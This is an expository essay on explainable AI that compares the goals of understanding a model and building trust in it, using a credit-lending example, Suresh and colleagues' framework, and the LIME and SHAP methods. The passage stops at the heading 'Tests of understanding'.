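# Building trust and understanding the model: two goals of explainable AI, and how an operator's machine-learning knowledge affects them

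## What explainable AI is asked to do

Explainable AI, or XAI, is a family of methods that give people information about why a machine-learning model produced an output, or about how the model works in general. Researchers, companies and governments want XAI to help people understand the models they deal with and to lead people to trust those models. They tend to state these two goals together, as if whatever served one would serve the other.

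The people concerned may have machine-learning knowledge (how to build, train and test models) or domain knowledge (the field the model works in, such as medicine or lending). An operator works directly with an AI system, giving it inputs and receiving or acting on its outputs, usually without having built it. Operators may have either kind of knowledge, both, or little of either.

### Why many models are hard to explain

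When a programmer writes a rule by hand, someone can look it up later. But when a model is trained, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers until the model's outputs fit past examples, and nothing in that procedure pushes the numbers towards ideas a person would recognise.

Even a small neural network's decisions can be hard to explain. A tutorial for AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM Research, trains a network on the records of 10,459 American homeowners who applied for a line of credit. The network predicts whether an applicant will keep up the payments or fall at least 90 days behind within two years. It takes 23 facts from the credit report, combines them in ten intermediate units, and produces two scores, one for "good" and one for "bad". It has only 262 adjustable numbers, but reading them would not tell a banker why the network turned someone down, because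 every fact feeds all ten units and every unit feeds both scores. The problem is worse in larger models, such as large language models, which have billions of these numbers.

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) calls a model directly interpretable if it is simple enough for most people to understand as it stands, as a small decision tree is. Other models need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The paper also distinguishes a global explanation, which describes the behaviour of the entire model, from a local one, which covers a single prediction.

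One of the tutorial's models for the credit data is a good example of a global explanation because the whole model is just two rules. It predicts "bad" if an applicant has a risk score (higher is better) of 75 or less and 17 or fewer accounts in good standing, or a score of 72 or less and more than 17 such accounts. It predicts "good" for everyone else. The model correctly classifies 69.7% of applicants who were not in its training data.

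A slightly more complex model from the same tutorial can illustrate a local explanation. It gives weights to a few dozen rules and credit figures, adds up whatever applies to the applicant to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For example, it adds 0.68 to *z* if at least a month has passed since the applicant's last credit inquiry, and subtracts 0.43 if the applicant's accounts average 52 months old or less. Listing these amounts for one person gives a feature attribution, which is an explanation that shows how much each input contributed to an output.

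This second model is right 72.6% of the time and the neural network 72.2%, so accuracy gives the bank little reason to use the network. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach argue that simple models come close to complex ones on many tasks, including some in criminal justice and healthcare, so choosing a simple model may not reduce accuracy. But organisations do not always start from scratch. The bank that Arya and colleagues imagine wants to keep its existing, complicated approval process, so only a post-hoc explanation will work. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach warn that post-hoc explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what the model actually computed, and that some methods give dissimilar explanations for similar predictions about similar cases.

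### One refused loan

Applicant 1272 in the tutorial has a risk score of 65, seventeen accounts in good standing and an average account age of 52 months. The network predicts "bad", as the two-rule model would have, and the bank refuses the loan. Three people have some interest in an explanation: the applicant, the loan officer who operates the model and makes the final decision, and the data scientist who built it.

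The applicant wants to know why the application was rejected and what would change the decision. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act both require lenders to explain credit decisions. To answer the second question, the tutorial uses a contrastive method, which looks for a similar profile that the network would accept and penalises both the number of facts changed and the size of each change. For applicant 1272, that profile has a risk score of 81 instead of 65, accounts averaging 66 months instead of 52, and a little over 21 accounts in good standing instead of 17.

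That is a correct statement about the network but rather poor advice, because the only way to make accounts fourteen months older is to wait. The tutorial also lets the method only raise values. The applicant is using 57% of the available revolving credit, and the data's documentation associates paying some of it off with lower risk. The method could never have listed that change, because it would mean lowering a value.

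The loan officer instead has to decide whether to follow the model. Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer similar past applicants. For applicant 1272, the toolkit picks out five. The closest carries 78% of the weight and closely resembles the applicant on 10 of the 23 facts. All five are marked "Bad". In the tutorial, the officer sees that the applicant poses a similar risk and turns the application down.

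This has a flaw that an officer would be unlikely to spot. The tutorial's code draws the five from people for whom the network itself predicts "bad", whether or not they later repaid. It then lists them under the column heading that records actual repayment elsewhere in the data. The officer learns that the network treats similar people similarly, but not whether it is right about any of them.

The data scientist mostly cares about the model as a whole. Before the bank uses it, someone has to defend it to managers, compare it with what lending experts know, satisfy a regulator, and consider whether it will work in a part of the country it was not trained on. Inspecting the model can also reveal mistakes that don't show up in accuracy figures. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell a case from the 1990s in which researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals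 could admit those at high risk. One model, a set of readable rules, predicted that asthma *lowered* the risk of death, because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well. A list of changes that would have got applicant 1272 the loan is much less useful for finding such an error.

### What the two goals mean

Mechanistic understanding is knowing how the parts of a model produce its output. Functional understanding is knowing what a model does, what it is for and when it fails, without knowing its inner workings. The distinction comes from psychology, where Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, apply it to both natural and artificial things. A loan officer could know that a model does badly on people with short credit histories without knowing that it contains ten intermediate units. *Explainable Artificial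 Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) suggests that functional understanding may be enough for most users in many cases. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) expresses reservations, arguing that aiming for functional understanding partly gives up on explaining why a model does what it does.

People use the word "trust" for several related ideas. Trust itself is a person's willingness to depend on a system when being wrong would have bad consequences. Trustworthiness is the set of system properties, such as accuracy, that would justify trust. Reliance is what a person does with the system's advice, regardless of whether they say they trust it.

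An operator's trust in a model can easily differ from their reliance on it. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that AI research still draws on, Lee and See class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They list factors that can keep the two from matching, such as workload, lack of time and the operator's self-confidence. A loan officer who has little trust in a lending model may still follow it because overruling it means an hour of paperwork. Another may trust the model but check every file because the bank insists.

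Trust building means raising or establishing trust, whether or not the system deserves it. Trust calibration means matching trust to what the system can do, which may mean lowering it. With a good enough system, building trust may be a rough way of calibrating it. The lending network is not good enough for that, because it gets about 28 in every 100 applicants wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experienced officer catches ten of those 28 mistakes but wrongly overrules four of the 72 correct predictions. Officer and network together get 78 applicants in 100 right. The bank then adds the panel of similar past cases to the officer's screen, and the officer finds it convincing and stops overruling the network. A survey would find that trust had gone up, and the bank might well count the panel a success, but only 72 decisions in 100 are now right. The officer can't tell from the panel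 which predictions are wrong, because it fills up with similar cases just as readily for those as for the correct ones.

A worse officer, who overrules the network mostly when it is right, would do better to trust it more. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what a system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They give real cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits.

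So an increase in trust is not necessarily good. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the field, arguing that many studies test whether explanations increase trust when they should test whether trust matches the system's actual capability. Sometimes an explanation is most useful when it lowers trust. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a system for rating teachers that relied only on students' test scores, and whose rating of one teacher changed dramatically from one year to the next. If the school's administrators had known that the system used only test scores, they could have trusted it less, with good reason.

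A person can trust a system the right amount for the wrong reasons. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that the automation literature considers trust appropriate when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. By this definition, an officer who accepts sound advice because the screen looks professional does not trust the system appropriately, and would presumably keep accepting the advice if it got worse.

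### How the field came to want both

Computer programs that explain their output are older than the current concern with opaque models. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, which were programs that reasoned with hand-written rules. MYCIN, an early expert system for diagnosing blood infections, could show a doctor which rules had contributed to a diagnosis, more or less as a by-product of how it worked.

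This did not last. In August 2016, DARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for the US military, invited proposals for a research programme. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes the early systems as explainable but too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Machine learning worked better but explained less. DARPA saw an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. That is a reasonable description of the methods it had in mind, though the near-tie on the credit data suggests that the tension does not show up on every task.

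DARPA wanted techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended user was someone who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue, or a test operator working out how to use an autonomous system in future missions. Both are operators in the sense used above, and neither has the job of building models.

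Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, describe the programme's aim as systems that users can understand and appropriately trust. Summaries of the programme sometimes drop the word "appropriately", which changes the aim from calibrating trust to building it. When the aim is calibration, an explanation that makes the analyst ignore a bad alert counts as a success.

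The literature differs on how the two goals are related. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) holds that people will either blindly accept or completely reject a system nobody understands, however safe it is, which makes understanding a condition of calibrated trust. For Lee and See, people rely on trust when a complete understanding is impractical.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) identifies understanding and trust as the two long-term goals beneath almost all the work it reviews, but objects to deriving what people need from their expertise or role. If trust stands in for understanding, that approach would offer understanding to the data scientist, who knows machine learning, and reasons to trust to the loan officer, who does not. Some earlier schemes for classifying users came close to this. The lending case gives some support to the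 objection, because the officer has to know when the model fails, which is a kind of understanding, and the data scientist has to judge whether the model is fit to use, which is a question about trust. This leaves open whether an operator's machine-learning knowledge decides which of the two goals matters or only which explanations will serve them.

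## Suresh et al.'s account of the two goals and why they are hard to separate

Suresh and colleagues object to inferring what people need from their expertise or role. The practice is appealing because, if it works, it offers a quick way to tell whether an operator needs understanding or trust.

### Sorting people by expertise or by role

In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni and colleagues (2018) reviewed 226 papers and sorted the goals of XAI by users' expertise, into three groups. AI novices use AI products but know little or nothing about machine learning. Data experts analyse data or know a field such as medicine, but generally don't know the technical details of the algorithms. AI experts design the algorithms. "User trust and reliance" appears under the novices and "model interpretability" under the AI experts, so anyone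 who reads only the headings will conclude that novices need trust and experts need understanding.

Mohseni and colleagues list "algorithmic transparency", which means helping users understand how the system works, as the first goal for novices. Data experts use explanations to check whether a model is trustworthy. Mohseni and colleagues say they separate the groups mainly for "organizational convenience", since a goal can belong to more than one group.

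Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort by role instead. They distinguish six:

- Creators build or own the system.
- Operators give it inputs and directly receive its outputs.
- Executors make decisions that the system informs.
- Decision-subjects are the people whom those decisions affect.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into training it.
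- Examiners audit or investigate it.

One person can hold several roles. In their loan example, the operators are the lender's customer-facing staff and the executors are senior employees. The executors have already decided how the lender will respond to the model's output, so the operators only pass the decision on. The officer who handled applicant 1272 had more discretion and was both operator and executor.

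Each role has a goal, and none of these goals is trust. Creators want to understand the system to improve it, and executors want to make good decisions. Operators want to be sure they are entering the right data or asking the right question, which may require some knowledge of the system's internals.

It does appear in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), by the same five researchers. The paper says that developers want to verify how a system works, while users want assurance that they can trust its outputs. It relates this to the software engineering distinction between verification ("building the system right") and validation ("building the right system"). Developers tend to care about verification, so they want to see the inner workings. Users care more about what the system does, so post-hoc explanations suit them. Preece and colleagues admit that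 they risk overgeneralising. They also say that users need explanations to decide whether and how to act on an output, and that reassurance alone won't help them decide.

Suresh and colleagues object to expertise scales that rank everyone from novice to expert, because people know different kinds of things and can apply knowledge from one area to another. They cite interviews in which medical practitioners asked for an "AI primer" but already knew from other clinical technology that a model's output would not be perfect, and could suggest cases to test it on. These practitioners would count as novices on a scale of machine-learning expertise, but a designer who treated them that way would fail to use much of what they knew.

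The problem with roles is that they mix up what people know with what they want. "Model consumer", a role in one of the schemes that Suresh and colleagues review, covers both doctors and patients, who need different explanations because only the doctors have medical training. An auditor may want to look at individual predictions as closely as a developer does, but know less machine learning. Needs can also change while the role stays the same. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) give the example of a doctor who wants an overview when learning to use a system that predicts patients' risks, and later wants to know how it reached its prediction for a particular patient.

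Both ways of sorting people also hide the goals they share. Suresh and colleagues think almost everyone involved with a model will want to trust it and to know how biased it is. Researchers usually treat finding errors as a job for developers, but an activist might want to find them too.

Roles can still be useful, though. A bank designing a screen for its loan officers knows their role long before it knows what each of them has studied, and the role is a reasonable first guess at what they need. How useful that guess is depends on how often it is wrong.

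In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report interviews with 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. People in different roles often wanted the same things explained in the same way, and those in more technical jobs didn't always want more technical detail. Hoffman and colleagues write in their guide, which is based on the interviews, that legal professionals must be able to "look under the hood", while one participant who developed and evaluated systems said, "I don't care much about the details of the algorithms." The sample was small, every participant had a postgraduate degree, and many had worked on military systems, so the interviews can't show how common such overlaps are. Hoffman and colleagues still arranged their guide by role, which suggests that roles remain useful for organizing this information.

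### Three kinds of knowledge in three contexts

Suresh and colleagues replace the types with two separate descriptions, one of what a person knows and one of what the person needs.

Suresh et al. divide knowledge into three kinds. Formal knowledge is textbook theory, which takes a long education to acquire. Instrumental knowledge is knowing how to apply theory, and people learn it by practising with tools. Personal knowledge comes from a person's own experience, includes memories and values, and is hard to write down.

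Each kind can occur in three contexts: machine learning, the data domain (the field the data come from), and the milieu. The milieu is the setting in which people use the model, from the physical room to the surrounding society. Suresh and colleagues give examples for all nine combinations:

| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of models and training | Familiarity with toolkits and off-the-shelf models | Tricks of the trade, such as which settings tend to work |
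| Data domain | Theories of the field, such as symptoms and treatments | Experience with related technology, such as medical devices | Memories of similar cases |
| Milieu | Theories about society, such as work on mass incarceration | Familiarity with everyday AI, such as virtual assistants | Lived experience, values and attitudes |

Machine-learning knowledge is in the top row and domain knowledge is in the middle row. Someone can have part of a row without the rest, as many people can run a toolkit without knowing the mathematics behind it. A loan officer with no machine-learning knowledge might remember hundreds of borrowers, know from experience where older credit-scoring software went wrong, and be suspicious of algorithms after reading about social media. Any of this could affect what the officer makes of an explanation.

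Suresh and colleagues use lending to illustrate the milieu, the least familiar part of their scheme. An explanation in machine-learning terms would describe a loan decision through the model's components. One in domain terms might add that the training data are uneven in a way that biases the output. They regard both as incomplete without the reasons for that unevenness, such as redlining (denying loans to entire neighbourhoods, often on racial grounds) or the difficulty that former offenders have in finding work. These reasons would be hard to fit on a loan officer's screen, but an auditor looking for discrimination would miss a good deal without them.

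### Goals, objectives and tasks

Suresh and colleagues describe needs at three levels. The top level has the two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. The level below has seven objectives, which people can achieve sooner and which contribute to the goals. The table gives an example of each objective from the lending case and the number of papers, out of 58, in which Suresh and colleagues found it.

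| Objective | Illustration | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Debug or improve the model | An officer reports a mistake that the network keeps making, and the data scientist fixes it | 21 |
| Ensure compliance with standards or regulations | An auditor checks the network for unlawful discrimination | 17 |
| Work out how to act on the output | The officer decides whether to follow a "bad" prediction | 13 |
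| Justify or explain an action that the output influenced | The officer tells applicant 1272 why the bank refused the loan | 21 |
| Understand how one's data is being used | The applicant finds out which facts the network takes from a credit report | 6 |
| Learn about a domain | An analyst looks for unrecognised signs that a borrower will struggle | 10 |
| Contest a decision | The applicant, or a lawyer, challenges the refusal | 7 |

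The bottom level consists of five specific tasks that people use explanations for: judging whether a given prediction is reliable; looking for mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour; finding out what information the model uses; working out how different factors influence the output; and learning the model's general strengths and limitations.

The scheme leaves out explanation methods because they are only ways of carrying out a task, and the best choice depends on the person and the objective. The contrastive explanation that applicant 1272 received could help someone who plans to apply again, but it is less useful to someone who thinks the refusal was unfair. Suresh and colleagues discuss an applicant from a redlined neighbourhood who is told that an extra $3,000 of income would have secured the loan. They argue that this explanation makes the applicant responsible for changing,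 and that evidence of arbitrary or discriminatory behaviour by the model would be much more helpful for contesting the decision.

### From one prediction to both goals

A task can serve several objectives, and an objective may require several tasks. The task of judging whether a single prediction is reliable illustrates this.

The network has predicted "bad" for applicant 1272. It is wrong about 28 in every 100 applicants overall, but it could be much more or less reliable for a particular kind of applicant. Suppose the bank looks up past applicants with similar profiles for whom the network also predicted "bad", and finds that 40 in every 100 repaid without trouble (an invented figure). A "bad" prediction for an applicant like 1272 would then be much less reliable than the network's overall error rate suggests.

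The officer can use this figure to decide how to act, and might ask for proof of income or offer a smaller loan instead of refusing straight away. The applicant could use it to contest a refusal, by arguing that the bank relied on a prediction it had reason to doubt. So the same figure serves two objectives, for two people who want different outcomes.

Over time it also serves both goals. After fifty such checks, the officer may notice that the network does badly with short credit histories and well with long ones, which is functional understanding. The officer will probably also trust the network less on applicants with short histories, and perhaps more on the others. It would be hard to say which checks were for understanding and which were for trust.

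### How far the goals come apart

Suresh and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve either goal directly, or any future method to address either one directly. Several of their remarks help explain why the goals are hard to pursue separately, though some are better evidence than others.

Both goals are difficult to define precisely, as Suresh et al. say. This makes it hard to prove that a method has achieved one goal and not the other, but it does not show that the goals are inseparable, because two vaguely defined goals can still be different.

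Suresh et al. also describe understanding as developing gradually through repeated exposure to a model, so a single explanation can only contribute to it. Trust that rests on experience develops in much the same way. Suresh et al. therefore recommend that researchers comparing similar explanation methods measure people's performance on tasks, which can be observed. For larger systems, they suggest studying whether people meet their objectives. They do not propose a test for either trust or understanding.

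The overlap in tasks is a stronger reason the two goals are hard to separate. If checking individual predictions contributes to both understanding and trust, a designer can't easily support one without affecting the other. A panel that the bank adds to help officers understand the network will also affect how much they trust it, whether or not the bank intends it to.

Suresh and colleagues add that understanding a model better may increase or decrease a person's trust in it. The two goals are therefore linked as cause and effect, but they are distinct, because a person can learn how a model works and trust it less as a result.

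Trust can also come from regulations and standards. A loan officer may accept a lending model because a regulator has approved it, much as people board aircraft without knowing how the engines work. A person can therefore trust a model without understanding it, which counts against any claim that the two goals are inseparable. Someone still has to understand the model, but that may be the regulator's engineer.

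Together, the remarks suggest that people can understand a model without trusting it, and vice versa, but that it is difficult to give an operator an explanation that affects only understanding or only trust.

### What the count of 58 papers can show

Suresh and colleagues tested their scheme on 58 papers about interpretability, which they found through keyword searches, citations and earlier surveys. They left out papers that introduced a technique without discussing who would use it. At least two of the researchers read each paper, recorded which kinds of knowledge and which needs it mentioned, and discussed any disagreements.

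Suresh et al. recorded the goal of building trust in 26 papers and the goal of understanding the model in 16. The most common kind of knowledge they recorded was instrumental machine-learning knowledge, which appeared in 23 papers.

These figures count what researchers wrote about. No users were asked what they need, so the figures can't rank people's needs, even though trust is well ahead. The researchers who invented the categories also did the sorting, and the sample seems to include papers they had used to develop the categories. The exercise mainly shows that the vocabulary is broad enough to describe the literature.

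The published lists of papers are another reason to be careful with the totals. Nine appear under both goals, so only 33 of the 58 papers appear under at least one goal. This is hard to reconcile with Suresh and colleagues' statement that the two goals underlie almost all the work. Perhaps the goals are so basic that many researchers don't state them, in which case the totals partly depend on what researchers chose to write down.

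The sorting is also debatable in places. Tomsett and colleagues appear under trust but not understanding, yet they say that creators want to improve their understanding of the system, and they mention trust only when summarising another team's experiment. Mohseni and colleagues also appear only under trust, although the first goal they give for novices is to understand how the system works. These two cases suggest that the figure of 16 for understanding is too low.

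The same lists allow a rough check on the inference that experts need understanding and everyone else needs trust. If researchers generally followed it, trust should show up mostly in papers about people without machine-learning knowledge. It doesn't. Exactly half of the papers, 29, mention machine-learning knowledge of some kind:

| | Papers | Trust | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention machine-learning knowledge | 29 | 14 | 9 |
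| Do not | 29 | 12 | 7 |

The two halves look much alike, so the expected pattern does not appear. This is weak evidence, because a paper may discuss several groups of people, and the group that needs trust may not be the group that knows machine learning. The second half also includes papers that say too little about people's knowledge to classify.

The counts are probably most useful for showing what researchers neglect. Eleven papers mention working out how factors influence an output, which is what a feature attribution is for. The two least common tasks, mentioned in only five papers each, are judging whether a given prediction is reliable and learning a model's strengths and limitations. A loan officer who has to decide when to overrule the network needs to do both.

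### What knowledge does in the framework

Suresh and colleagues describe needs separately from knowledge, so in their framework both operators with little machine-learning knowledge and experts may have either goal, building trust or understanding the model, and any of the seven objectives.

Suresh and colleagues use a person's knowledge mainly to decide what form an explanation should take. For someone who works with machine-learning toolkits, an explanation might refer to the toolkits' components. Someone who has tinkered with code but never studied machine learning might do better with an interface for changing inputs and watching the result. A person who has followed news reports about harmful recommendation algorithms may already be suspicious, and could start with a summary of the model's strengths and weaknesses. They also draw on research about "chunking", how experienced people group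 details into larger concepts. A loan officer may think of "a thin file" where the network has several separate facts about accounts and their ages, so an explanation for that officer could use the larger concept.

They are not entirely consistent about this. They write that people with practical machine-learning knowledge and people with practical domain knowledge "may have different interpretability needs", which sounds like the inference they reject. The examples that follow are about how to present an explanation, so Suresh et al. may only have meant that the same need calls for different interfaces. Elsewhere they say that a person's needs may change as they become more familiar with a model, which would mean that knowledge does affect needs, at least over time.

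The framework describes people's needs separately from their machine-learning knowledge, but the paper does not test whether the two are independent. They could still turn out to go together, and finding out would take studies of people with and without an AI background. Separating them makes it possible to ask the question, whereas a scheme that defines an expert's needs by expertise assumes that the two are linked.

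### Whose goal is trust?

The goal of building trust is the weakest part of the framework. Some of the 26 papers that Suresh and colleagues list under it concern "appropriate trust", which is a matter of calibration. Others are about steering how trust develops, or about getting people to adopt a tool and keep using it. These aims can conflict. If officers stop overruling the network because a new panel looks convincing, the bank has achieved adoption without calibrated trust. The total of 26 doesn't show how many papers address each aim.

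Suresh and colleagues do exclude from their framework one goal found in a few papers, which is using explanations to persuade the user. Their framework covers needs that people have themselves, and persuasion is a need that someone else, such as the company deploying the system, imposes on the user.

That rule is sensible, but Suresh et al. don't follow up its consequences for trust. A loan officer who wants to make good decisions has no reason to want more trust in the network than it deserves. The bank may well want more, because it has paid for the network and every overruled prediction takes up staff time. Under the rule for persuasion, the framework should include calibrated trust, which is the officer's goal, and exclude building trust beyond that, which is the bank's. Suresh et al. also name adoption as a need that does not quite fit, yet the 26 papers include one on trust for the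 sake of adoption.

How hard it is to separate trust from understanding depends on the kind of trust. Trust building is easy to separate, since a confident tone or a well-known brand might raise trust without teaching people anything about the model. Calibrated trust is more closely tied to understanding, but how closely depends on the decision. A published accuracy figure might calibrate an officer's trust in the network as a whole, but it would not help the officer pick out the wrong predictions, which takes some functional understanding.

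### How later researchers have used the framework

Later researchers have used the objectives more than the two goals. Liao and Varshney list the usual roles, pairing developers with debugging and decision-makers with appropriate trust. They then say that such lists are not detailed enough and turn to Suresh and colleagues' division between knowledge and objectives.

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) based a survey on six situations in which a person might want an explanation, such as improving a model, auditing it or getting support for a decision. The situations are similar to Suresh et al.'s objectives, but none of them is "building trust". They asked 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers with investing experience to rate, from 1 to 5, how important twelve qualities of an explanation are in these situations. The crowd workers were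 not asked about model improvement.

Priorities depended on the situation. Faithfulness to the model averaged 4.66 for auditing and 4.10 for assessing what a system can do, while ease of understanding averaged 3.60 and 4.24. The two groups did not differ significantly in how their priorities shifted between situations. These results give limited support to the decision to start from objectives, because the participants were rating imagined tasks and might want something else when doing real ones. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that the samples were small.

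Other researchers have continued to sort people into user groups. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024), a survey of the field, repeats Mohseni and colleagues' list of goals for each group. It also reports a finding that a framework based on 58 publications, evidently Suresh and colleagues', helps researchers design more precise evaluations, but Suresh and colleagues called this benefit speculative.

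*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) associates simplicity with end-users, trust-building with managers, and efficiency with developers. Seven years earlier, Preece and colleagues associated trust with users. The two papers link trust to different groups, which suggests that a person's role does not determine whether they need it.

Two papers from 2026 keep the roles but connect them to decisions or questions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) asks researchers to state who can act on their findings and which decisions the findings support, which is close to naming an objective. *GFGE* (2026) expects developers, domain experts and affected users to ask different questions about the same system. It bases the choice between a directly interpretable model and a post-hoc explanation on the question, the available evidence and the consequences of a mistake.

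## What it means to understand a model, and how it is tested

People who say they want to understand a model may want at least four different things. The table illustrates them with invented facts about the lending network.

| What someone might know | Lending example | Kind of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Why one output occurred | High debt pulled this applicant's score down | Usually functional |
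| How the model behaves overall | It nearly always refuses people with low risk scores | Functional |
| Where it fails | It is often wrong about people with short credit histories | Functional |
| How its internal parts compute | One of the ten intermediate units responds to missed payments and raises the "bad" score | Mechanistic |

Someone could understand a single output mechanistically by tracing the calculation through the network unit by unit. Most explanations that operators see instead link the inputs directly to the output.

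A person can have some of this knowledge and lack the rest. The two-rule model from the credit tutorial is so simple that anyone who reads it knows both how it behaves and how it computes. It is still wrong about 30 in every 100 applicants, and the rules don't show which ones. To find out, the bank has to compare the predictions with what borrowers later did.

### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

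Feature attributions address the question of why one output occurred. LIME, a widely known method for producing them, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They reasoned that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply for inputs close to the one in question. LIME has four steps:

1. Perturb the input. The software makes thousands of altered copies, for example by deleting random words from a document or changing some of the facts in a loan application.
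2. Query the model. The software runs every copy through the model and records the output.
3. Weight the copies, so that those most like the original count most.
4. Fit a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. Its weights are the explanation.

In symbols, for a model *f* and an input *x*, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

The first term measures how badly *g* matches *f* near *x*. The second penalises complexity, so that the explanation stays short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error for the mismatch:

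L = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Here *z* is an altered copy and *z*′ is a readable version of it, such as a list of which words are present. The weight π(*z*) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how far "nearby" extends. Someone has to choose σ, and a different choice can produce a different explanation.

LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

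### SHAP: dividing up the difference from the average

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all describe an output as a sum of contributions. Their own method, SHAP, starts from the model's average prediction, φ₀, and gives each of the *M* inputs a contribution φ, so that

*f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on three facts, with higher scores favouring approval. The average score is 0.60, and one applicant gets 0.35. SHAP might account for the difference like this (all the numbers are invented):

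0.60 − 0.20 (debt) − 0.10 (short credit history) + 0.05 (income) = 0.35

To arrive at the −0.20, SHAP in effect reveals the applicant's facts one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected score. The order matters if the facts interact. Suppose this model is fairly tolerant of debt or a short history alone, but not of both together:

| Order of revealing | Change from debt | Change from short history |
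|---|---|---|
| Debt, then history | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| History, then debt | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| Average | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Income adds 0.05 wherever it comes in the order. SHAP takes the average over all possible orders, which for input *i* gives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*M* − |S| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and *v*(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

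These are Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive method meets three conditions at once. The contributions must add up to the model's output, and an absent input must get a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, regardless of the other inputs, its contribution must not fall.

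In practice, the software has to approximate, because the lending network takes 23 facts and there are more than eight million sets of facts to consider. Most models also can't run with a fact missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants. For simplicity, it often assumes that the facts are independent of each other. Credit facts are related, so the software may query the model about impossible people, such as someone whose accounts are on average older than their oldest account.

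### What the officer learns from the three numbers

The officer now knows that the applicant scored well below average, that debt accounts for most of the gap, and that income helped a little. This helps the officer see, for example, that correcting an out-of-date debt figure could change the score.

The officer still doesn't know whether the model is right about this applicant. A contribution of −0.20 describes how the model used the debt figure, and it would look the same if the model had greatly exaggerated the danger of debt. Nor does the officer know whether the same debt would count as heavily against someone with a long credit history. (In this example it would not.)

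The numbers are also a poor guide to what would change the decision. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores 0.50 or more. If the lender replaced the applicant's short history with histories drawn at random from other applicants, the model would give 0.53 on average, which is enough for approval. An officer who simply removed the −0.10 for a short history would get 0.45 and expect a refusal, because the averaging behind the numbers hides the interaction between debt and history.

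*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes this misunderstanding when engineers hand a model over to decision-makers. The engineers supply a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. The decision-makers want to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention and whether the data are reliable in all conditions, neither of which they can learn from the list.

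### Clear explanations can be wrong about the model

How easy an explanation is to read has little to do with whether it is faithful to the model. "Refused mainly because of debt" would be clear even if the model had actually relied on the applicant's postcode.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways in which LIME can go wrong. First, the explanation may be unable to express what the model does. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of important patches cannot show this, because the tone covers the entire picture. Second, the model's behavior may be too complicated for a weighted sum to match, even close to the input. They note that the software can estimate how well the simple model fits and show this to the user. An officer who saw a poor fit would at least have a reason to ignore the explanation.

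Measuring faithfulness is hard because, for most complex models, nobody knows the correct explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by training models that used at most ten inputs for any prediction, so they knew which inputs mattered. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is a good result, but these models were simple enough to interpret without LIME, so the result is weaker evidence of how faithful LIME is on models that do need it.

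Even a faithful local explanation can mislead people about the rest of the model. Applicant 1272 has a risk score of 65, and the two-rule model predicts "bad" for anyone with that score, however many accounts they have in good standing. It would be correct to tell the officer that the number of accounts made no difference here, but an officer who concludes that it never does may be surprised by the next case. At a risk score of 74, the model predicts "bad" for an applicant with 15 such accounts and "good" for one with 20.

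### Tests of understanding

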